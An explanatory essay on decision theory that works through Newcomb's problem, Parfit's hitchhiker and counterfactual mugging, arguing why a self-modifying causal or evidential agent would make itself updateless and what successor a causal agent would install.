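# Why self-modifying agents would become updateless, and what that argument shows

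## Predictors, updating and the wish to have committed in advance

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. Most of the theory takes the agent's way of choosing as given and asks which act is best. But some agents can also influence how they will choose later, such as a program that can edit its own code or a person who can sign a binding contract. Since about 2009, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that such an agent would make itself "updateless", meaning that it would adopt a rule covering every situation it might face and follow that rule even when later evidence made another act look better. The argument comes from a few cases in which someone predicts what the agent will do, and the agent ends up wishing it had committed to a choice in advance.

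### Expected utility, causal and evidential

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is given the act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

In the cases below, dollars stand in for utility. The quarrel between the two main theories is over the word "given". Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it in the ordinary sense of conditional probability: how likely is the outcome, supposing one learns that the agent has done this? Causal decision theory (CDT) takes it to mean the effects of the act alone: how likely would the outcome be if something reached in and set the act, leaving alone everything the act does not cause? MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories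 with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantities that the two kinds of agent maximise as

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

Here E is the expectation, D is the decision, Obs is what the agent has observed, and "do" marks an intervention from outside. Both formulas contain Obs, so both agents update (revise their probabilities based on what they have observed) before choosing an act. Such agents are called updateful.

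The two theories can disagree only when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. The easiest way to build such a case is to include a predictor, a being who forecasts an agent's choices from the agent's code, brain or character and acts on the forecast.

### Four cases

**Newcomb's problem.** The physicist William Newcomb devised this case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in B if and only if she forecasts that the agent will take only B. She then leaves.

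An evidential agent calculates that taking B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes B alone. A causal agent reasons that B is already full or already empty. If q is the probability that B is full, taking B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. The causal agent therefore takes both, and it usually gets only $1,000 because the predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves B empty.

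A day earlier, before the forecast, the same causal agent would want to make a precommitment, an act that fixes its later choice in advance. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who can make resolutions that they are certain to carry out and cannot reconsider. A causal agent with this ability would resolve to take only box B, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill it. Once the million was in place, the agent would still wish it were free to take both boxes.

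However, a causal agent does not want to bind itself against every act that would be bad news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In that world, the causal agent would turn down a binding promise never to smoke, because the promise would not affect the lesion. It wants to bind itself in Newcomb's problem because doing so changes what the predictor does.

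In **Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes**, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in B if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing B full, would leave A behind. The condition "on seeing B full" is needed because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, if she forecast only whether the agent would take one box or two, an agent that took B alone only when B was empty would falsify every forecast, and the story would contradict itself.

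Here the evidential agent takes both boxes, as the causal agent does, because once it can see the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box. The predictor foresees this too, so B is nearly always empty, and either agent can expect about $11,000. Had they bound themselves beforehand to leave A behind whenever B was full, they could have expected 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The last term is the $1,000 they could still take if the predictor erred and left B empty. Both agents would choose to bind themselves this way. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold, since it expects to do worse if it sees the boxes.

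In **Parfit's hitchhiker**, named for the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Neither kind of agent pays once it is in the city. Yudkowsky explains in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the causal agent refuses because nothing it does there can put it back in the desert. The evidential agent already knows that it got out, so paying would bring no further good news about its escape. Both agents can foresee this reasoning while still in the desert, so they cannot honestly say they will pay, and the driver leaves them. If she reads honest and dishonest answers equally well, either agent expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that had bound itself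 to pay would expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* recounts, suggests that forming a firm intention to pay is harder than it sounds. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mildly nasty toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink, and anyone who sees this clearly at midnight will struggle to form the intention. The hitchhiker has the same trouble and needs something that will still hold once it reaches the city.

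Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent boxes. In both cases, a benefit worth a million dollars goes to those who would give up a thousand afterwards. Yet many people feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to distrust intuitions about either case.

In **counterfactual mugging**, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, provided she predicted that it would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the game when the predictor turns up, explains the rules and reports that the coin landed heads. The case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), which uses larger stakes and has the sides of the coin the other way round.

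| | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = +$45 | $0 |
| After seeing heads | −$10 | $0 |

The agent wants the same things in both rows. All that has changed is the probability of tails, which was one half and is now zero, so the $100 drops out of the sum. Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay after heads. Both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, though for the causal agent, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in *Updateless Decision Theory*, note, the offer must come before the predictor has taken her reading of it. (They also assume that the agent gives no weight to the thought that it might itself be a simulation running in the predictor's head.)

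This is the hardest of the four cases to accept. The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box has a million dollars. But the agent who pays after heads gets nothing in return, though it would have done well if the coin had landed tails.

A card game with an ordinary opponent has the same structure, so the problem doesn't depend on the predictor's outlandish powers. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she does best to show it and lose nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so when she hides her card he concludes that it is high, and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is therefore 50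 cents. If she visibly commits to never showing her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. When Alice draws a low card, she is in the same position as the agent who has seen heads, because keeping her commitment costs her 25 cents and she would have benefited from it only if she had drawn a high card.

### Choosing a policy

The top row of the mugging table compares two policies. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, so with two possible observations and two possible actions there are four policies. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to a fixed earlier state of belief, and follows it even after observations have changed its beliefs. In the notation above, it maximises over policies and leaves out Obs. It pays the mugger because "pay if asked" was worth $45 by the beliefs it held before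 the toss. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory along these lines in 2009, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such agents are called updateless because they select a policy before they update on what they observe.

Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses its observations to determine which part of its policy applies. The policy may prescribe one action on heads and another on tails, for example. But the agent does not re-evaluate the policy itself in light of what it observes.

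abramdemski and JoshuaFox give a small example of why an agent should choose a whole policy rather than choose each act separately by its old probabilities. Somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. A simulation works out what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. An agent that picks each act separately may settle on $10 if it expects its counterpart to do the same. An agent that chooses one policy for both sides of the coin gets $20. Dai's first version had this flaw, and he fixed it by having the agent choose policies.

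An agent that chooses among policies after conditioning on heads will still find that refusing is best. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that to act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose among policies and stop conditioning on observations. They also treat being updateless as separate from being causal or evidential. Each theory has an updateless version, and an agent following either version leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, whether or not it can see the million.

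### Dynamic consistency and reflective stability

An agent is dynamically consistent if it never predictably comes to want to depart from the plan it now thinks best. People fail at this even when no predictor is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who means to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence first each time she could save. She gives a reward more weight as it gets closer, so her preference reverses as the time to save approaches, although she has learned nothing new.

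An agent is reflectively stable when, judging by its own way of deciding, it has no wish to replace that way of deciding. Yudkowsky calls this "reflective consistency" and argues that it is more demanding than dynamic consistency. Anyone who foresees abandoning a good plan would rather have a later self that stuck to it, so every failure of dynamic consistency is also a failure of reflective stability. But an agent can fail to be reflectively stable without being dynamically inconsistent. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in box A if and only if she believes that the agent will choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet, without calculating anything. An agent that maximises expected utility would want to switch to choosing alphabetically before she made her prediction. Yet there is no plan of action here that it would later abandon. It wants to change how it chooses,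 because taking box A on the strength of a calculation would not earn it the million.

Some writers use the term more strictly. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* requires that an agent able to build a successor would build only one that thinks as it does in the relevant respect. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility meets some threshold, has no incentive to change itself. But it might also accept a plan to turn itself into a maximiser if that plan met the threshold, so it fails the stricter test.

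Defenders of the causal agent in Newcomb's problem can deny that it is dynamically inconsistent in any damaging sense. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at every moment, and committing early has a different effect from choosing late because only the early commitment affects the prediction. Yudkowsky grants that the agent's preference between outcomes never reverses, though he does not think this settles the matter. He sees much less room for argument about reflective stability. If a causal agent that cares only about money compares its present code with a copy amended to take only box B in Newcomb's problem, and does so before the prediction is made, it will expect the amended code to earn $1,000,000 and the present code $1,000. Whether that counts against causal decision theory as an account of rational choice is a separate dispute.

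Most people can do little about the wish to have committed in advance. To bind themselves, they would need something like a contract with a penalty clause or a physical restraint, and they would have to foresee the particular predicament, which the victim of the mugging does not. An agent with access to its own code could try to modify itself to deal with all such predicaments at once, including those it has not thought of.

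## The argument from self-modification, premise by premise

An updateless agent does what its earlier self would have wanted it to do, so an earlier self that could rewrite the agent would make it updateless. abramdemski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, calls this step straightforward, and assumes that the agent can predict the results of modifying itself reasonably well. This short version of the argument leaves several other assumptions unstated. The full version below includes them.

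1. At some time t the agent can rewrite itself, and it ranks its possible successors by their expected utility, using the beliefs and values it has at t.
2. Every policy is available as a successor. However one assigns actions to the observations that might come after t, the agent can write a successor that would act that way.
3. Rewriting costs nothing and always works.
4. Payoffs depend only on behaviour. Two successors that would do the same things in all circumstances have the same expected utility, however they arrive at their choices.
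5. Therefore the agent installs the policy with the highest expected utility under its beliefs at t.
6. That successor has no reason to rewrite itself again.

### The premises

The ranking in premise 1 depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. Putting the policy in place of the act and leaving out Obs, as MacDermott and colleagues do for updateless agents, one can write the value at t of a policy π as

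V_t(π) = E_t[U | the successor follows π], for an evidential agent

V_t(π) = E_t[U | do(the successor follows π)], for a causal agent

The subscript t means that the expectation is conditioned on everything the agent has observed up to t and nothing later. A causal agent counts only the effects of the rewriting, which makes a great difference if a predictor has already made its prediction. U is what the agent values at t, so the agent will want a successor that has the same goals.

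*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a simple formal model for premise 2. It treats a policy as a set of observation-action pairs, and a self-modifying action as one that forces certain pairs into the policy. Memory counts as part of the observation, so a policy can respond to anything the agent remembers. The model is heavily idealised. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two actions has 1,024 possible records to respond to and 2^1024 policies to rank, a number with 309 digits. The agent would not have to list them all, because a program that stored the beliefs held at t and worked out the best response from them when needed would behave the same way. But the earlier self must still know what it might observe. *Embedded Agency* says that updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible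 situations".

Premise 3 allows the agent to install whichever policy ranks highest without weighing the gain against the resources needed to make the change or the risk of making it incorrectly.

Premise 4 is what Demski and colleagues call a fairness assumption. In their example, an environment may fairly punish agents for walking east, since they can choose another direction, but not for running on a particular kind of processor. To make this exact, they replace each self-modifying act in a policy with a harmless one that looks the same from outside, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. They then write the behaviour that the modification would have produced directly into the policy. The result is the effective policy, which describes what an onlooker would see the agent do. Under the fairness assumption, two policies with the same effective policy have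 the same expected utility. The predictor who rewards only agents that choose alphabetically, without calculating, violates this assumption because her reward depends on how an agent thinks.

### When updating is already the best policy

None of this yet gives the agent a reason to change. An agent that updates also follows a policy, which is to take whatever act looks best after each observation. If this policy already has the highest value at t, the agent gains nothing by installing another.

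To see when it does, split the value of a policy into branches, one for each observation o the agent might make before it acts:

V_t(π) = Σ_o P_t(o | π) × E_t[U | o, π]

That is, take the probability of each observation, multiply it by the expected utility in that branch, and add up the results. (For a causal agent, read "given π" as "if the agent installs π".) As written, both factors may depend on the whole policy. Suppose, however, that two conditions hold. The agent's policy makes no difference to how likely each observation is, and the expected utility in each branch depends only on the act taken in that branch, π(o). The formula then becomes

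V_t(π) = Σ_o P_t(o) × E_t[U | o, π(o)]

Each act now appears in exactly one term, so the agent can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. The factor P_t(o), if positive, doesn't affect which act maximizes its term. The best act in branch o is therefore whichever act has the highest expected utility given o. An agent that updated on o would choose the same act.

For example, suppose someone hears a weather forecast before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The forecast is for rain with probability 0.4 and for dry weather with probability 0.6. The true chance of rain is 80% after a rain forecast and 5% after a dry one. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1, and getting soaked lowers it by 10. Taking it only when the forecast is for rain is worth 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.7, while always taking it is worth −1 and never taking it is worth −3.5. If she updates on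 the forecast and then decides, she will follow the best of these policies without comparing them, because the forecast doesn't depend on what she would have done had it been different.

Most decisions are like this, and economists usually model choice over time as though all decisions were. Hanany and Klibanoff write that the standard approach treats a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice to which the agent commits in advance. They call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, meaning that an agent that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule will still want to do what it planned. That justification supports updating only where updating carries out the plan. Where the two conditions fail, an agent that wants to carry out the best plan has a reason not to choose by its updated beliefs.

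An agent that chooses whole policies does as well in ordinary cases as one that updates. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* observes that conditioning on what one has seen is usually the best policy, and that a policy-selecting agent can always imitate an agent that conditions on its observations, though the reverse isn't always possible. At t, the best policy is worth at least as much as the policy of updating, because updating is one of the candidates.

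### How the branches come to interact

In counterfactual mugging, the second condition fails. The two branches are heads and tails, each with probability one half whatever the policy. The agent decides only on heads, where the predictor asks for $10. But its payoff on tails is $100 if its policy is to pay on heads and nothing if it is to refuse. Before the toss, a policy of paying is therefore worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and the act "pay" enters into both the heads term and the tails term.

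Once the agent has updated on heads, it considers only the heads term, in which paying loses $10. Ignoring the tails term would be harmless if that term were the same under both policies, as the "dry" term is when someone decides what to do about a forecast of rain. Here the tails term differs by $50, and the updateful agent ignores that difference. Alice's card game works the same way, because what she loses when she draws a high card depends on whether she would have shown a low one.

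Parfit's hitchhiker violates the other condition. Whether the agent would pay once in the city affects its probability of getting there, which is 0.99 if its policy is to pay and 0.01 if its policy is to refuse. After arriving, an updateful agent assigns probability one to being in the city whether it pays or refuses, so paying seems to lose it $1,000 for no benefit. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same form, since what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects how often it sees one.

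A causal agent can do better by committing to a policy than by choosing after it updates, even when there is only one branch. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about the contents of box B before it chooses, so it has nothing relevant to update on. But it values taking B alone differently before the prediction than when it chooses, because only a commitment made before the prediction affects what is in the box. For a causal agent, choosing branch by branch therefore agrees with the best policy only if the two conditions on the branches hold and the agent assigns an act, when it chooses, the same effects it earlier assigned to a policy containing that act. An evidential agent doesn't have this problem with the opaque box, because it treats taking B alone as evidence that the box is full at both times.

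### A coin of unknown bias

An updateless agent sometimes uses evidence even when a predictor is involved, as Demski and colleagues show with a variant of the mugging. The predictor's coin may now be biased, and the agent initially regards every degree of bias as equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the predictor lets the agent watch some demonstration flips of the same coin. She then tosses it. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, she decides whether to give the agent $100. The problem has two versions, which differ in what she considers in making that decision.

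In Version A she asks herself what the agent would have done on heads after the very demonstration flips it saw. Let h be the probability of heads in the light of those flips. A policy of paying after them is then worth

h × (−$10) + (1 − h) × $100 = $100 − $110h

which is positive if h is below 10/11 and negative if it is above. The best policy is therefore to use the demonstration flips to estimate the bias and to pay only if heads was less likely than 10/11. With all biases equally likely at the start, a run of n heads and no tails makes the probability of another head (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads in a row it is exactly 10/11, and the agent is indifferent. After ten it is 11/12, so paying is worth about −$0.83 and the agent should refuse. If one of the ten flips had been tails, the probability would be 10/12, and paying would be worth about $8.33.

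In Version B the predictor does not confine herself to the flips the agent saw. On tails she gives the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would pay, summed over all the demonstration flips it might have seen. Take some particular run of flips that has probability q of turning up and makes the probability of heads h. Adding "pay after this run" to the policy costs $10 with probability q × h. It also raises by q the chance that she hands over the $100 on tails, and it does so whatever the demonstration flips turn out to be. Before the demonstration, the probability of tails is one half. The addition is therefore worth

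q × (½ × $100 − h × $10) = q × ($50 − $10h)

This is positive for every possible h, so the best policy is to pay regardless of h. Even after ten heads in a row, the sum in brackets is about $40.83.

Demski and colleagues sum up Version B by writing that the evidence is irrelevant and that the agent treats the coin as fair. If we count the probabilities as above, whether this is true depends on the stakes. If the predictor asked for $60 instead of $10, the sum in brackets would be $50 − $60h, and the best policy would be to refuse once h passed 5/6. The evidence affects how likely the agent is to have to pay, but not how much a disposition to pay earns on tails. When the predictor asks for $10, the cost is too small for this to change the best policy.

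In both versions an updateful agent refuses, because it has seen the coin land heads by the time the predictor asks for money. The updateless agent never treats that final toss as a reason not to pay. Whether it takes the demonstration flips into account depends on whether the predictor did so when she worked out what the agent would do. Demski and colleagues generalise this using the same division into branches. An updateless agent will behave updatefully in a branch if its act there has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches and on the probability of every branch. So it acts as if it had updated wherever updating is beneficial according to its fixed earlier beliefs. That is nearly everywhere in ordinary life, so an observer might see nothing unusual in its everyday behaviour.

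### Why one change is enough

An agent able to rewrite itself might adopt, at every moment, whatever precommitment is best by its beliefs at that moment. If the premises hold, this amounts to making a single change at the first opportunity.

Suppose an agent can rewrite itself on Monday, before the predictor tosses her coin, and again on Tuesday, after the agent has seen heads. On Monday the best precommitment is to pay. On Tuesday, judged by the beliefs the agent would have if it had kept updating, the best precommitment is to refuse. If the agent chooses again on Tuesday, it refuses. The predictor foresees this, so Monday's commitment earns nothing on tails. The commitment is worth $45 on Monday only if it also settles what the agent does on Tuesday. An agent that renewed its commitments each day using its latest beliefs would still be updateful.

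Comparing effective policies gives the same result. On Monday, the agent could adopt the policy "commit to paying, then on seeing heads rewrite yourself as an agent that refuses". In effect, this policy refuses on heads, so it is worth $0 and is worse than "pay on heads, and leave yourself alone". Monday's agent has therefore considered every later rewriting and rejected those that would make things worse by its Monday beliefs.

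The agent also cannot do better by waiting until it knows more. A plan to wait, gather evidence and then choose a policy based on it is itself a rule that assigns actions to observations, so it is one of the policies the agent ranks at t. If it ranks highest, the agent installs it, or something that behaves identically. Committing early does not stop the agent from benefiting from what it learns later, because the policy can prescribe different acts after different evidence. This reply needs premise 2 to hold in full. If the agent failed to foresee some observation, or could fix only part of its behaviour on Monday, it would still have something to decide on Tuesday.

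Line 6 of the argument holds for similar reasons. A successor that only looks up its actions in a table doesn't rank anything, so it has no preference about rewriting itself. A successor that keeps the beliefs held at t and still ranks policies by them will never find a policy that scores higher than its own. It may find one that scores equally well, which is why the theorem Demski and colleagues prove for agents that choose whole policies rules out only a strict preference for self-modification.

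### What exactly follows

An updateful agent will want to rewrite itself if it gives any nonzero probability to a problem in which some policy is strictly better than updating, and expects to lose nothing elsewhere by adopting that policy. Such an agent is not reflectively stable. For example, an agent might expect a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the mugger and otherwise only problems like the umbrella one. It gains $0.000045 in expectation by rewriting itself to pay her, which is reason enough if rewriting is free. If it expected only problems like the umbrella one, it would gain nothing by rewriting itself and could stay as it is.

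Showing that an updating agent would want to change itself takes weaker premises than showing that it would become updateless. It will want some change if it can adopt even one better policy and would gain more from that policy than it loses by switching. But it could change only how it behaves towards muggers and continue to update everywhere else. The claim that it becomes updateless throughout requires that it can rank and install every policy. Even then, it would in practice depart from updating only where the branches interact.

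The successor is updateless relative to the agent's beliefs at time t. It doesn't follow the policy that was best by the agent's earlier beliefs, or by an ideal starting point that a wiser agent would have chosen. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes this explicit by describing the successor of a causal agent as one that judges all later acts by their causal consequences as seen from t. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give a simple example in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases her forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent judging from any time after its birth will favour taking both boxes, so it is too late for a commitment to help.

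Version B of the biased coin shows how much the timing of self-modification can matter. A causal agent that rewrites itself before the demonstration flips will install the policy of paying regardless. Suppose instead that it first gains access to its code after seeing ten heads in a row, but before the final toss and before the predictor examines it. It now gives heads a probability of 11/12, so the expected cost of paying $10 is about $9.17. It gives tails a probability of only 1/12, and in that case a policy of paying after ten heads raises the chance that the predictor hands over the $100 by only 1/11, because a run of ten heads had that probability at the outset. The expected benefit is therefore about $0.76, and the agent installs a policy of refusing. It has the same values and evidence as the agent that modified itself earlier and then watched the same ten flips, but the two will act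 differently from then on.

Once the agent has made the change, the beliefs it held at t keep determining its choices, however outdated they become. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which the mugger returns a week after an updateless agent has paid her, asks the same question, and explains that she is using the same coin flip as before. The agent's fixed beliefs still give each side of the coin a probability of one half, so the calculation has the same result and the agent pays again. If she returned every week for a year on these terms, the agent would pay $520 in total while knowing that the coin had landed heads. Under its beliefs from before the toss, the arrangement has an expected value of 52 × $45 = $2,340. An agent that first gained access to its code after seeing the coin land heads would install a policy of refusing her every time.

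## What a causal agent would turn itself into

A causal agent chooses a successor by comparing what each possible rewriting would cause, and no rewriting can affect what has already happened. So the agent will want its successor to treat two equally accurate predictors differently if one gathered her information before the rewriting and the other afterwards. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online encyclopedia entry, illustrates this with a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m.

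### The 7 a.m. example

At 9 a.m. a predictor will present the agent with Newcomb's problem, with the same sums and 99% accuracy as before. She bases her forecast on a scan of the agent's brain or code. In one version she will scan the agent at 8 a.m., and in the other she already scanned it at 6 a.m.

The agent may also have to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone of itself. In this game, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The clone may have been made at 8 a.m. or at 6 a.m., and we can assume neither player knows which of them is the original.

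Here is what the causal agent, deliberating at 7 a.m., expects each kind of successor to earn:

| | Successor takes only B, or cooperates | Successor takes both boxes, or defects | What the agent installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan at 8 a.m. | $990,000 | $11,000 | Take only B |
| Scan at 6 a.m. | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Take both |
| Clone from 8 a.m. | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Clone from 6 a.m. | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect |

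A scan at 8 a.m. shows the code that the agent installed at 7, so installing a successor that takes only B causes the predictor to fill the box 99 times out of 100. People who disagree about what to do once the boxes are on the table tend to agree that someone who can commit before the prediction to taking one box should do so. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. A clone made at 8 a.m. also inherits whatever the agent installed, so an agent that installed cooperative code will face a clone that cooperates too.

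In the 6 a.m. rows, q is the probability that the predictor fills box B, and p is the probability that the clone cooperates. By rewriting itself at 7, the agent cannot change what a scanner recorded at 6 or affect a clone that already exists separately, so it uses the same q and p for every successor it considers. Against the clone, cooperating earns 2 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages 2p. Defecting earns 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 2p + 1.

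The predictor's foresight affects how high q is, but it does not change which successor the agent installs. From her 6 a.m. scan, she can work out that the agent will rewrite itself at 7 and what the new code will do at 9. Arbital stresses that she expects to face the same 9 a.m. algorithm whether she scans early or late. The agent knows this too. Since it can tell that it will install a successor that takes both boxes, it concludes that q is only 0.01 and expects to earn $11,000. It would be glad to learn that it was about to install the other successor, because q would then be 0.99. But a causal agent counts only what its choice causes, and the rewriting does not cause q to change. It therefore calculates that a successor that takes both boxes will earn $1,000 more, whatever q is.

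The same is true of the 6 a.m. clone. It gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7, and because it runs the same code, it makes the same change. The two then defect against each other and get 1 each, whereas a pair that separated at 8 would get 2 each.

### The successor's rule

At 7 a.m. the agent can install a general rule that covers these problems and others like them, so it doesn't need to foresee these particular ones. People usually describe this rule in terms of logical decision theory, a family that includes timeless and functional decision theory. An agent that follows one of these theories chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm.

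*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display can tell what the Venusian one shows, although neither calculator affects the other. A logical decision theorist thinks of its choice as like the result of that calculation. It leaves box A behind and cooperates with its clone, regardless of when the scanning or copying happened.

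Logical decision theorists call the causal agent's successor Son-of-CDT. Arbital describes it as applying logical decision theory to correlations formed after 7 a.m. and CDT to those formed earlier. The clock time is shorthand for a more exact condition. Arbital's *Son of CDT* states that the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation.

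The two descriptions do not always cover the same cases. Suppose that at noon some strangers, who have had no contact with the agent or its code, write an identical program. This correlation arises hours after the rewriting, but the rewriting did not cause it. Judged from 7 a.m., the strangers' program has some fixed probability p of cooperating, so Son-of-CDT defects against it, whereas a logical decision theorist would cooperate with its own double.

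Sometimes the successor won't know when the predictor made her scan. Let r be the probability that she made it after 7, in which case the choice of successor affected her forecast. Taking only B then gains $979,000 with probability r and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − r, so the best policy is to take only B if r is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Against a predictor of unknown history, Son-of-CDT would therefore nearly always behave like a logical decision theorist, taking both boxes only if it is almost certain that she made the scan before it existed.

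### Copying and the optimization target

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* brings out the role of timing by giving one agent two chances to rewrite itself, one on each side of a copying:

1. At t = 1 the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2 someone copies it.
3. At t = 3 each of the two resulting agents can rewrite itself.
4. At t = 4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with the payoffs given above.

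At t = 1, the causal agent sees that whatever code it installs will end up in both players. If it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, it will get 2, so it does.

Suppose instead that the agent misses this chance and is still a causal agent at t = 3. The other player now exists separately, and the agent compares 2p with 2p + 1 and declines to rewrite itself. Its twin does the same calculation and also declines. Because they are identical, either both will rewrite themselves or neither will, and both would be better off if they did. The causal agent ignores this because its own rewriting does not cause its twin's.

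If a programmer could edit one of the two agents at t = 3 and leave the other alone, she would do best for the edited agent by making it defect. The causal agent is in a different position, but it evaluates its own rewriting as though it were this programmer.

The agent wants the highest possible payoff at both t = 1 and t = 3, but it evaluates its possible actions differently at the two times. At t = 1 it holds fixed everything that its actions from t = 1 onwards do not affect. By t = 3 it also holds fixed the other player's behaviour. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its method of constructing counterfactuals, which are its suppositions about what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent's optimization target drifts over time even if its preferences never change, because the agent treats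 more and more of the world as settled.

The agent will pay to stop this drift. In an example from Arbital, a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem might pay $100, or even $100,000, for an armed assistant who will shoot it if it does not leave box A behind. Later, if it unexpectedly gets the chance, it will pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, because it can then take the $1,000 in box A. If it paid $100 each time, it would finish with $800. By the figures above, an assistant it could not dismiss would have been worth up to $979,000 to it before the scan.

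If the causal agent rewrites itself at time t, the drift stops, because its successor keeps maximising V_t(π) with t fixed. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, this successor does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but still does badly in those that began before t.

The analysis was meant to answer the suggestion that people building an intelligent machine might leave decision theory to the machine, because a capable system would notice and correct its mistakes. A self-modifying causal agent does correct some of them. But it has reason only to get better at hitting the target it has when it makes the change, so it won't replace that target with one that also covers scans and copies made before the change.

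### Would it write in the exception?

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls the causal agent's successor "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT" (timeless decision theory). In a 2009 online discussion of the theory, a critic objected that even a causal agent has no reason to cripple itself by adding a clause that brings back its old algorithm whenever the prediction was made before seven o'clock. At seven, the critic argued, the agent is choosing between two programs, plain TDT and the version with this clause, rather than between boxes. A predictor who examined the agent at 6:59 would know which program it was about to adopt, and would fill box B if she foresaw plain TDT.

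Yudkowsky replied that the clause earns the agent an extra $1,000. With the clause, the successor also takes box A when it meets a predictor who looked before seven, and including the clause does not affect what that predictor put in box B. A causal agent does not reason that the predictor already knows it will change its code. If it did, he said, it would be a timeless agent and would have taken one box to begin with.

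Yudkowsky is right by the causal agent's own method of calculation. If the agent gives probability b to meeting a predictor who scanned it before 7, the clause is worth b × $1,000. That amount is small if such predictors are rare, but it is positive, and we are assuming that rewriting is free. The agent would be indifferent to the clause only if it were certain that no such predictor existed, and would leave it out only if writing it cost more than b × $1,000. The critic's argument is the familiar case for taking one box, applied to the choice of code at 7 a.m. instead of the choice of boxes at 9 a.m. The critic is right that agents who leave out the clause tend to end up rich. But a causal agent that isn't persuaded by this correlation when it faces the boxes has no more reason to be persuaded by it when it chooses its code.

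The critic later attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about self-modification, which causal decision theory in its usual form does not cover. He had assumed that the old algorithm would select a new one without specifying its individual decisions, while Yudkowsky had assumed that it would specify them. The critic allowed that Yudkowsky's assumption might be closer to the original theory.

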